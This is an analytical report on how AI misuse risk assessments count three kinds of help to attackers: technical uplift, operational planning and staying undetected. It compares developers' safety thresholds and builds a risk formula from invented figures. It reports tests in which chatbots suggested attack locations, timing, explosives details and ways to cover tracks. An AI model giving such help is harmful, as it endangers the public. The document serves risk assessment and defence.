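# Technical uplift, operational advice and attacker security in AI misuse risk assessment

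## Three kinds of help an AI system can give an attacker

An AI misuse risk assessment estimates how much deliberate harm people could do with an AI system, and how much of that harm depends on the system. AI developers, government bodies and independent researchers carry out these assessments, mostly on chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and on the models behind them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against its developer's intent. Weapons of mass destruction and hacking get most of the attention, and assessors usually ask whether the model gives people technical ability they would otherwise lack. But an attacker also has to plan and to avoid arrest for long enough to act, and a model can affect both.

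Imagine a man who wants to attack people at a public event and who already owns a simple weapon that he knows how to use. He has no accomplices and has never planned anything of the kind. Over some weeks he talks to a chatbot, which helps him put his plan in order, points out a mistake in it, and suggests how to keep other people from noticing. Now suppose that an assessor tests the same model for weapons knowledge. Whatever the model knows about chemistry or biology, this man needs none of it: he has the same weapon with the chatbot as without it. On that measure the chatbot has added nothing, and the measure is right as far as it goes. Yet he may now be likelier to carry out the attack, and somebody may be less likely to stop him first. (Or more likely, since a company's servers now hold his conversations.)

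The gap matters because developers can use such tests to argue that a model is safe. In the argument that Shah and colleagues call "inability", the developer tests the model on tasks that stand in for dangerous capabilities, and concludes from its low scores that misuse is implausible and the model needs no special protections. That conclusion covers only attacks that depend on the tested capabilities. This may be nearly enough for a biological weapon, because so few people could make one that production is plausibly the *bottleneck*, the step at which most attempts fail. Shah and colleagues consider only harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, which excludes an attack by a man with a simple weapon. But his use of a model would still be misuse, and a test of weapons knowledge doesn't show whether the model could help with his plan.

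### Basic terms

*Uplift* is the change that access to AI makes to what an attacker can achieve, relative to a stated baseline. The *baseline*, or counterfactual, is what the same attacker could do without the AI system, for example with web search, manuals or a human adviser. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn the two into a ratio:

U = HAI / H

H is how well people do a task with ordinary tools, and HAI is how well they do it with the model as well. If U is 1, the model made no difference; if U is 5, people did five times as well with it. Where people cannot do the task at all without the model, H is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite in such cases and call for the closest scrutiny, because the model has turned someone incapable into a threat. They also want the model to attempt the task alone, so that researchers can tell whether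 a person collaborated with the model or only relayed its output. For the imagined plotter and his weapon, U is 1, but the formula can also be applied to tasks that don't involve weapons.

A *threat actor* is a person or group that might carry out an attack, and assessors describe one by skill, resources and intent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes: skill with AI models, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The plotter would rank near the bottom on most of them. All six are capacities, so the list leaves out intent. It also leaves out skill at staying hidden, and an assessor who wants to estimate effects on attacker security has to add both. A *threat model* is a stated account of who attacks, by what steps and with what harm.

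A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, though developers word these levels differently. *Safeguards* are measures to keep users from getting dangerous help from a model. They include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations for signs of misuse, and restricting some models to vetted users. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording a request so that the model gives help its safeguards should have withheld. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. What a model can do and what a user can get out of it are therefore separate findings, and an assessor should state whether the safeguards were on.

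### What each kind of help changes

*Technical capability uplift* is added ability to make or use the means of attack, such as a weapon or a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). *Operational guidance* is advice on organising and carrying out an attack. It covers targets, timing, logistics, tactics and the review of earlier failures. *Operational security* is how well an attacker avoids discovery or interruption before, during and after the attack.

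Using AI can both improve and weaken an attacker's security. A chatbot may give good advice on discretion, but to get it the user has to type his intentions into a commercial service. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said that it can disable accounts and work with law enforcement when it detects misuse. An assessor therefore needs to estimate the *net security effect*, which can be negative. It is the security that AI use gives an attacker minus the exposure that it creates through logs, account bans and reports to police.

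All three kinds of help can appear in a single test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested each other's models. *Το ChatGPT παρείχε οδηγίες για… παρασκευή βομβών και hacking* (2025), a Greek news report from News 24/7, says that an OpenAI model gave researchers weak points at sports venues, instructions for explosives and advice on covering one's tracks. According to the report, the public versions have extra filters. Labelling the whole exchange "bomb-making" would miss the other two kinds of help, so assessors should classify each piece of help separately.

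The word "operational" causes some confusion here. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that terrorist groups use AI for "operational assistance", giving examples such as surveillance, target selection and basic bomb-making guidance. In the same article, Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, describes an "operational middle ground", away from the catastrophic scenarios that dominate public discussion. Both reasonably distinguish practical help from exotic weapons, but that is a distinction of degree, and how sophisticated help is doesn't determine whether it is technical or operational. Even basic bomb-making advice is technical because it concerns the means of attack, while advice on timing is operational even when it is very sophisticated.

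### Borderline cases

Some help, such as troubleshooting, is harder to classify. If an attacker's device does not work and a model finds the fault in an hour when he would have needed a month, the help is technical because it concerns the device. The month saved measures the size of the uplift and is not a separate kind of help. A shorter preparation may also give the police less time to notice the attacker, and that effect belongs in the estimate of security, as long as the assessor does not count the same month twice. Troubleshooting can also help a builder survive his mistakes and so become more capable. "Trial and error can kill you", one former Boko Haram fighter told Juelich. If the plan failed rather than the device, help with working out why is operational guidance.

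The kind of help a translation gives depends on the text, so translating a weapons manual is technical help and translating a message between organisers is operational help. The baseline usually matters more than the kind of help, since free translation software existed well before chatbots and would often have been good enough.

Help with hiding is the easiest kind to misclassify. Code that conceals a malicious program from security software is technical help, because the concealment is a property of the tool and the tool may not run without it. Advice that conceals a person from the police concerns operational security. In line with this distinction, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives evasion of defences no separate score, because it assumes that the chance of success at the other steps already includes it. An assessor who reused those figures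 and added a bonus for evasion would count the same effect twice. The two categories overlap when security software catching a program can lead investigators to its owner. Code that hides the program then also protects the person, so the assessor has to split the effect or state which category it belongs to.

### Compared with what

The kind of help a model gives an attacker is a separate question from how much better off the attacker is than he would have been without it. People often confuse the two, usually by treating "uplift" as if it meant technical uplift, so that an interest in planning or secrecy looks like a departure from counterfactual reasoning.

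A dispute over tests that GAO ran in spring 2026 shows the difference between asking what kind of help a chatbot gives and asking how much that help adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere. GAO investigators got attack-planning information from four chatbots. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four suggested a location and three suggested timing, alongside technical information about explosives and the electrical grid. Anthropic asked whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. Anthropic's question applies to a suggested date as much as to a formula, so it is not a reason to leave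 dates out of an assessment.

Juelich's interviews have the same gap. In Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, one former commander sorted his group's use of AI into weapons, surveillance and planning, which comes close to the division used here. His "surveillance" covered watching both the enemy and the group's own camps, so it falls under both guidance and security. But Juelich cautions that her study cannot determine whether AI measurably improved what the group could do. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that reports on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model, also rarely include a baseline.

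Operational guidance is a broad category, since even maps, calendars and train timetables help a plotter. A risk assessment can include it without making every useful product look dangerous if it compares the AI system's help with what an attacker could get without the system. If a public calendar gives the same date as the chatbot, that piece of advice provides no uplift, whatever its kind. This comparison matters more when operational help is counted, because so much of the raw material is already public.

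U is calculated the same way for operational guidance. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts score written attack plans out of ten, and that people with web search average 4 while those who also have a model average 6. U is then 6/4, or 1.5. The scores measure *plan viability*, which is whether a written plan could work, not the chance that a real attack succeeds. The experts could also record the share of plans without an obvious giveaway, and if that share rose from 40 to 50 per cent with the model, U would be 1.25. This second figure would cover only the model's advice, not the trail that a user leaves with the AI company, which doesn't appear in the written plan. The net security effect could therefore still be negative, and an assessor would need other evidence to find out.

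### Why one baseline does not fit all three

The natural comparison for technical facts is a textbook or a web search, because that is where a person without AI would look. How much the facts help also depends on the attacker's starting point. Zhang notes that an expert needs only marginal assistance, while a novice may depend on the model for work that experts find routine, so the same answer can help one attacker a great deal and another not at all.

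Operational advice draws on practical know-how. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, distinguishes this know-how, which comes with experience (*mētis*), from abstract technical knowledge (*techne*). He disputes the common belief that terrorists can get reliable operational knowledge online without training camps or practice. If he is right, the help a plotter would want from an AI system is better compared with help from an experienced accomplice, or a handler who directs the attacker from a distance, than with a web search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, supports this comparison by listing manpower, expertise, time and money as things that AI lets individuals and small groups do without.

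Kenney's distinction also gives reason to doubt a chatbot's practical advice. A language model learns largely from text, so if text conveys practical know-how poorly, the model may too. Unlike a manual, it can answer questions about the user's own circumstances and about what went wrong last time. Whether that makes it nearly as useful as an experienced adviser is an empirical question.

The choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose that plotters with an experienced accomplice, and no AI, would also score 6 in the invented example. The model's uplift is 1.5 against web search but 1 against the accomplice, meaning no uplift. Both figures are correct, but for different attackers. The imagined man has no accomplices, so his baseline is web search and his own judgement, and the comparison with an accomplice shows only how good the advice is. A cell with a competent handler already has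 most of what the model offers. Zhang argues that organisation limits what an attacker can attempt, and that an assessment of technical factors alone may miss this limit. If a chatbot raises the limit at all, it probably does so most for people who work alone.

Assessing attacker security also requires comparing the AI system with a human accomplice, because the two expose a plotter to different risks. An accomplice can talk, lose his nerve or turn out to be an informer. A plotter who consults a chatbot instead avoids those risks but faces the risk of a stored record. An assessor who compares only the quality of the advice will miss this trade-off.

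Estimates of uplift also depend on what "without AI" means when attackers can use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that state-linked groups typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out their schemes with other models. A developer will find less uplift from its own model if it assumes the attacker already has the others than if it assumes the attacker has only books and search engines. Zhang says that assessments with unmatched assumptions each measure "a delta against a different zero", and two developers could report quite different uplift for equally capable models just because their baselines differ.

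## What developers' safety frameworks and public rules count

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. A framework's wording largely determines which kinds of help a company looks for before it releases a model. Most thresholds concern making weapons or breaking into computers. Some of the language also covers planning, and a little covers secrecy, but usually in places where it triggers no new safeguards.

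### Making a weapon and using it

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices enough help to "create known biological or chemical threats". The word "create" limits the threshold to technical capability uplift, but OpenAI's evaluations also cover what comes before and after creation. They follow a biological threat through five stages, from the first idea through acquisition to release. Whether they include operational guidance depends on the questions. A question about release can concern how the weapon behaves physically, which is technical, or where and when to release it, which is operational. OpenAI's two examples of what it tests are troubleshooting in the laboratory, which is technical, and ordering materials over the internet, which is closer to logistics.

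This version of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the 2025 definition of "Critical", the level above High.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, uses a broader phrase. Its first threshold is for systems that can significantly help people "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Obtaining a weapon may mean buying or stealing it, which depends more on contacts and discretion than on laboratory skill, and deploying it takes a plan. Read literally, the threshold covers some operational guidance, but the "and" means that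 help with deployment alone would probably not meet it. A separate threshold for novel weapons lists agent design, validation, formulation and dissemination as tasks that "design and deployment" can include. The list is open-ended, but every item on it is a scientific task.

Planning counts more clearly in the thresholds for hacking, because the model may run the attack itself. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can "devise and execute" new attacks on well-defended targets when a user gives it only a goal. Such a model has to order the steps and change course when one fails. A model can also reach Critical just by finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. OpenAI first gave a model this rating in September 2026, and its *Path to Astra* attributed the decision to the model's ability to find and exploit such flaws without a person guiding each step.

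A report on cyber risk from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, collects the hacking thresholds of its member companies. Microsoft's "Medium" level includes "generic target identification and planning (but not execution)", while its "High" level requires meaningful uplift in creating and conducting highly disruptive attacks. Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, one of which is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Fraud may require no technical skill, so this threshold doesn't depend on technical uplift. An unattributed entry, apparently Google's, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage, so help with planning or concealment would count if it made success more likely. This is the broadest wording in the collection, but the developer has to work out how to measure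 the effect.

### The assumed attacker and the baseline

The thresholds also differ in the assumed attacker and in what that attacker could have done without the model. The cyber entries for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google in this table come from the Frontier Model Forum.

| Threshold | Attacker | Stated baseline | Help it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novice with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Technical |
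| Anthropic, existing chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None in the threshold | Technical, plus some operational help with obtaining and deploying |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced team | Best AI models of 2023 | Technical, up to dissemination |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None needed; the model may act alone | None | Technical, or planning and execution by the model |
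| Amazon, cyber | Moderately skilled person | Publicly available research and tools | Technical |
| Microsoft, cyber, High | Low- to medium-skilled person | None | Technical, plus help with conducting attacks |
| Meta, cyber, fraud | None | None | Any that leads to the outcome |
| Google (apparently), cyber | None | None | Any that adds enough expected harm |

OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so a model's uplift doesn't shrink when rival chatbots improve. Amazon's baseline moves as public tools get better, so the same model adds less over time. OpenAI does consider competitors when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

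A human adviser is the better comparison for practical advice, but neither OpenAI's baseline nor Amazon's includes one. Anthropic does use a human comparison for novel weapons, asking whether the model could replace "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". An assessor could ask the same question about an experienced organiser or handler, but Anthropic asks it only about scientific expertise.

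Of the hacking thresholds in the table, only Amazon's and Microsoft's specify an attacker, and neither attacker is an expert. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks generally set no threshold for skilled, well-funded groups, even though such groups could do the most damage. These groups may need little technical help, and a test designed around novices would miss any other help they got from a model.

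The thresholds also depend on vague adjectives such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum accepts that developers must use their own judgment about what qualifies. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero for commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and they measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. For operational help, the weak search for new risks is probably the more serious fault, because a company that looks only within fixed categories is unlikely to discover that its model gives useful help outside them.

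### Avoiding detection

OpenAI's entry on nuclear and radiological weapons covers models that could speed up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected". OpenAI thus sees concealment as part of what a nuclear plot requires. But it treats nuclear weapons as a "research category", which it studies without setting High and Critical levels.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, mentions attacker security more directly. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document sorts hacking help into three tiers. The lowest tier includes "operational security guidance extending campaign longevity", or advice that helps attackers continue for longer before someone stops them. Examples in the middle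 tier include models that can run long, stealthy campaigns or operate consistently enough to avoid discovery.

OpenAI treats stealth as serious when the model carries out the attack and as minor when the model advises a human attacker. That ranking may be right if the advice is no better than what attackers can already find. But an extra month undetected could matter a great deal to a criminal group, and an example in a table does not measure that effect.

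Both companies treat the risk that AI use will expose an attacker as a safeguard. OpenAI lists usage monitoring as a possible defence, reasoning that monitors can catch malicious users before they do unacceptable harm. Anthropic recommends measures to quickly detect and act on breaches of its rules for users. An assessor who wants to know the net effect on an attacker's security therefore has to combine material from different parts of these policies, because advice on concealment belongs under the model's capabilities and the risk of being caught through the chatbot belongs under safeguards.

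### What the laws add

The wording of developers' safety frameworks now has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to test only for technical uplift therefore has few other testing commitments it could be fined for breaking.

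Legal definitions of serious harm set lower thresholds than the companies' own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document OpenAI wrote for regulators includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack on a crowd with ordinary weapons can kill more than 50 people, but whatever its scale, it would fall outside the document's main categories, which are hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN).

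For CBRN weapons, the regulatory document covers steps from design and acquisition to "release, distribution, and use", which leaves room for operational guidance. In OpenAI's testable risk tiers, however, the middle tier concerns novices who "create" known threats, with the tools of 2021 as the baseline. The top tier includes deployment as an example of what a model might do autonomously. The tiers therefore have no clear place for helping a person who plans to use a weapon, although such help fits the definition of the risk.

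### Terrorism as a missing category

In *Closing the Gap*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Heath (2026) compares how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat terrorism. He finds that none of their safety frameworks makes it a distinct risk area, although OpenAI mentions terrorists as possible users of CBRN weapons. All three companies ban terrorist use in their usage policies, the rules that customers must accept.

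Heath also looked at system cards, the reports that developers publish about their tests of new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes extremism in a benchmark of disallowed content. Anthropic used extremism as a red-teaming scenario for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so a reader cannot tell whether the tests covered attack planning or mainly propaganda. A disallowed-content benchmark also measures whether a model refuses, not how much uplift it would give a plotter if it complied.

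According to Heath, public bodies leave a similar gap. The EU Code does not list terrorist use of AI as a separate risk, and the UK's AI Security Institute names criminal misuse but not terrorism. The AI risk framework from the US standards agency, NIST, does not mention terrorism either. The United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism has published a guide with a risk assessment template, but the guide is voluntary and places no duties on developers. A proposed US law would have the Director of National Intelligence report to Congress each year on terrorist use of AI, but it would not require developers to test anything.

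Heath consults for OpenAI and Anthropic as a red-teamer and founded a company that works on red-teaming results, so he has an interest in the additional red-teaming he calls for. But anyone can check his main finding against the frameworks, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk categories support it. He also acknowledges that some terrorism scholars think the danger is overstated and that terrorists' use of AI is still mostly experimental.

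Heath's categories don't match the ones needed to assess operational help. Terrorism is defined by motive, but the same advice on timing is useful to an attacker with no ideology. A terrorism category would also include recruitment and propaganda, which are different problems. A company could add one and test only for propaganda, or could test for attack planning without using the word "terrorism", much as Microsoft includes planning in its cyber levels. His comparison shows that the frameworks don't single out terrorists' use of AI for assessment. Whether they count operational help depends on the wording of each threshold.

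### Why companies keep thresholds narrow

OpenAI's framework bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, it tells the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If useful advice on logistics could trigger these measures, every competent chatbot would probably have crossed a threshold already, and the thresholds would no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

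Tracking technical ability also makes sense where a lack of it is the main obstacle to an attack. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to novel chemical and biological weapons. As long as an attacker cannot make or get the weapon, a better plan for using it kills nobody. Laboratory knowledge is also easier to test before release than the quality of an attack plan, and OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk require that it be measurable. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that the attacker could not have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with older tools, which rules out most attacks with simple weapons.

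Usage policies handle the rest. They are stronger than thresholds in one respect, because a ban on helping terrorists applies to every model from its release, whatever its capabilities. OpenAI followed this reasoning in 2025 when it took persuasion out of its framework and left it to rules on model behaviour, a ban on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic likewise writes that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns other than catastrophic risk. This division is reasonable for a lone plotter with a simple weapon, because existing models can already give him the help he wants. Refusing him, and reporting him if necessary, does more good than halting work on the next model.

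### Planning within a catastrophic attack

The argument is weaker for attacks that could kill thousands. These also need planning and secrecy, so their scale is not a reason to leave out help with either. The claim about bottlenecks holds only while the attacker can't make the weapon, and a threshold for novices marks the point at which a model starts to make that possible. Once the attacker can make it, the outcome depends more on what else he has to do without getting caught. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum says that critical bottlenecks may occur at any stage.

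A trained chemist might already be able to make a weapon but have never organised anything in secret. A model would add nothing to his ability to "create" a threat, and he isn't the novice that OpenAI's threshold describes. If the model made him a competent planner, a catastrophic attack would become more likely, but his technical uplift would still be zero. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes a skilled team, but the specialist the model would replace is a scientist rather than a planner.

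The present thresholds can be defended where an attacker depends on the model for the weapon. Safeguards on the technical steps then protect the whole chain, because he has no use for a plan without the weapon. This defence doesn't cover the chemist or someone who gets his technical help from a different model. Usage policies forbid helping either of them, but enforcement requires someone to recognise what they are doing. A safeguard designed to detect dangerous chemistry may let through a question about schedules or deliveries because nothing in it looks dangerous.

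Developers could deal with this without a new risk category. OpenAI already requires its staff to identify the plausible ways a given release could lead to severe harm and to match each with safeguards. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that using a model will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". It expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it. Because the standard concerns the likelihood of harm, a complete argument would have to cover help with planning and concealment as well as with making the weapon.

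## Putting the three kinds of help into one risk estimate

To argue about how likely an attack is, an assessor has to combine technical, operational and security effects in one estimate. Adding up three scores would give the wrong answer, because a good plan doesn't make up for a weapon that fails, and a working weapon is useless to a man under arrest. Every part of the attack has to succeed, so the assessor should multiply the chances instead. A simple formula for this, which is only an illustration and uses invented figures, is:

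expected harm = N × c × e × s × D

N is the number of attempts in a year, and D is the average harm from a successful attack. The other three terms are the probabilities that the means of attack work (c), that the attacker carries out the attack successfully if the means work (e), and that nobody stops the attacker first (s). Technical capability uplift raises c, operational guidance mostly raises e, and the net security effect raises or lowers s.

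Suppose that without AI an attacker has c = 0.10, e = 0.50 and s = 0.20. His chance of success is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1.0%. Different kinds of help change that chance as follows.

| Help from AI | c | e | s | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| Technical only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.0% |
| Operational and security only | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 2.6% |
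| All three | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 5.2% |

A test of technical knowledge would not measure the operational and security help, which raises his chance of success more than doubling c does. The figures show that such a case is possible, but they aren't evidence that real chatbots raise e or s by this much.

The separate gains also don't sum to the combined gain. Technical help alone adds 1.0 percentage point and the other two kinds together add 1.6, but all three add 4.2, because each kind increases the effect of the others. An assessor who wants to state how much of the increase comes from technical help therefore needs a rule for dividing it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from a team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, uses Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could change. It applies them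 to the logarithm of total risk, which turns a product into a sum, so each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one. On that scale, doubling c accounts for 42% of the increase from all three kinds of help, and the changes in e and s account for 58%.

### How much technical help can add

If c is 0.9, as it might be for the imagined plotter with his simple weapon, perfect technical help can raise it only to 1, a relative gain of 11%. With e and s at their original values, his chance of success rises from 9% to 10%. The operational and security help in the table would raise it from 9% to 23%.

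Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, may be a real case of AI helping with a step that was already easy. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that language models write effective phishing emails, but that the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck, though they accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. The counts also don't measure whether each message fooled more people.

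At the other extreme, c is close to zero. Suppose only one attempt in 10,000 to make a biological weapon would work. With e and s at their original values, the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 100,000. The operational and security help in the table still multiplies that chance by 2.6, but this adds fewer than two chances in 100,000. Technical help that raised c to 0.10 would multiply it by 1,000. This supports developers' focus on weapon-making in such cases.

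A tiny change in probability can still be worth counting when D is very large. If ten people a year tried, and each success would kill 10,000 people, the operational and security help would add 1.6 expected deaths a year. This help also adds more risk as technical barriers fall. The same improvement in e and s raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by 1.6 in 100,000 when c is 0.0001, but by 1.6 in 100 when c is 0.10. An assessor should therefore reconsider operational help whenever an AI system makes the weapon easier to build, even if its operational advice hasn't improved.

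### Time and the risk of discovery

An attacker who prepares for longer gives other people more chances to notice him. A simple way to express this is:

s = exp(−λT)

T is the number of months he spends preparing and λ is the rate of discovery per month. A λ of 0.2 means about an 18% chance that someone discovers him in any given month. Over eight months, s is exp(−1.6), or 0.20. If a chatbot helps him finish in five months, s rises to exp(−1), or 0.37, the figure in the table. Advice on secrecy can raise s by lowering λ instead. Lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.125 over the same eight months would also give 0.37.

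Technical help can therefore improve an attacker's security without making a weapon any more likely to work. Suppose a chatbot only saves three months of building time. With c still at 0.10 and e at 0.50, the chance of success rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. A test that scored only whether people built a working product would miss this gain, so testers should also record how long people took. A chatbot can also reduce an attacker's security by encouraging him to try a more ambitious weapon, because the extra preparation exposes him for longer. At λ = 0.2, about three and a half extra months would cancel the benefit of doubling c.

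Using the chatbot also creates a risk of discovery. If the provider's monitoring adds 0.15 to λ, the attacker who finishes in five months has an s of exp(−1.75), or 0.17. This is lower than the 0.20 he would have had over eight months without AI, so the net effect on his security is negative. The net effect would be zero if monitoring added 0.12. If the chatbot only saved him time, his chance of success is 0.9%, slightly lower than without it. If it also raised e to 0.70, his chance is 1.2%, which is higher than without it even though his security is worse.

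If he consults the system in only one of the five months, and the provider's monitoring affects only that month, s is 0.32. If he runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on his own computer, there is no provider to monitor him, and s stays at 0.37. The same advice can therefore leave him better or worse hidden than before, so an assessor needs to specify the kind of access as well as the kind of help. The month-by-month version understates the provider's advantage if the company keeps old conversations and reviews them later.

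The exponential formula assumes that the rate of discovery stays constant, which is unlikely. Buying materials or approaching an accomplice may be much riskier than reading. Saving time may not help if the danger comes from particular actions. For example, with a 10% chance of discovery at each of fifteen risky actions, s is 0.21 whether they take five months or eight.

Cybersecurity experts whom the SaferAI team consulted discussed the effect of speed on ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. They thought working faster might help attackers at a stage where the risk of detection is high, but that speed matters less against automated defences. They also warned that trial and error at another stage could attract attention. An AI system that helps attackers try many things quickly could therefore shorten an attack but make detection more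 likely.

### Counting each effect once

The time an attacker saves is easy to count twice. Suppose help saves the attacker three months, and an assessor cuts T from eight months to five. The assessor then also raises c, because the attacker could use those three months for another try at building the weapon. But if the attacker uses them that way, T is still eight months. The assessor has to decide whether the attacker would finish early or try again, or give some probability to each.

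A similar problem arises if an assessor estimates e from the share of past plots that ended in a successful attack. That share already counts arrested plotters as failures, so multiplying it by s would count their arrests twice. To avoid this, e should be the chance of success for attackers who had working means and were not stopped beforehand. The assessor also needs a rule for whether interruptions during the attack count toward e or s, since either is reasonable.

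The SaferAI team defines each step of an attack conditionally, asking its experts how likely an attacker is to succeed at a step given that he succeeded at the one before. To avoid double counting, it sometimes sets the success rates of reconnaissance and resource gathering to 100%, as it does with evading defences. An attacker who fails completely at either of those first two steps never begins the attack, so the failure shows up as fewer attempts. An attacker who does them badly is less likely to succeed at the later steps.

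Even without double counting, multiplying averages can give the wrong result if the parameters are related. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent and that this "is rarely justified". The formula above has five parameters, so there are ten pairs that might be related. For example, a capable attacker is likely to be good at several things.

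Suppose that half of attackers are skilled, with c = 0.18, e = 0.80 and s = 0.35, and half are unskilled, with c = 0.02, e = 0.20 and s = 0.05. The averages are still 0.10, 0.50 and 0.20, and their product is still 1.0%. But the skilled half succeed 5.0% of the time and the unskilled half almost never, so the true average is 2.5%. The error is nearly as large as the combined effect of operational and security help in the table. Estimating risk separately for each type of attacker reduces this error, which is one advantage of the SaferAI team's nine scenarios. They range from an amateur who alters invoices to a leading state's espionage unit.

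### More attempts, or different ones

AI may also increase N by tempting new people to try or by letting existing attackers try more often. Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt and 1.0% succeed, which gives one successful attack a year. A chatbot then convinces another 100 people, who are less capable, that they could succeed, and 0.2% of them do. The average success rate falls from 1.0% to 0.6%, but the number of successful attacks rises to 1.2 a year. An assessor who measured only the chance of success per attempt would conclude that the risk had fallen. Visible monitoring could reduce N by deterring some people from trying.

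The SaferAI team estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each makes. Some of its experts doubted that better technical help would bring many newcomers into ransomware, because the hardest part is getting into an established criminal group, and one group had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers might work alone with old, public code, though victims may not take threats from an unknown name seriously. The experts agreed that automation could save a lot of work but found it hard to judge whether groups would want to attack more often, since this might be too risky and draw attention. Across the nine scenarios, attempts per attacker were never the largest source of change.

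Operational guidance can also raise D, because choosing a different target may change how much harm a successful attack does. Better targeting belongs in D if assessors count any completed attack as a success, and in e if they count only attacks that cause a stated amount of harm. Either definition works as long as they use it consistently.

### Where published risk models put detection

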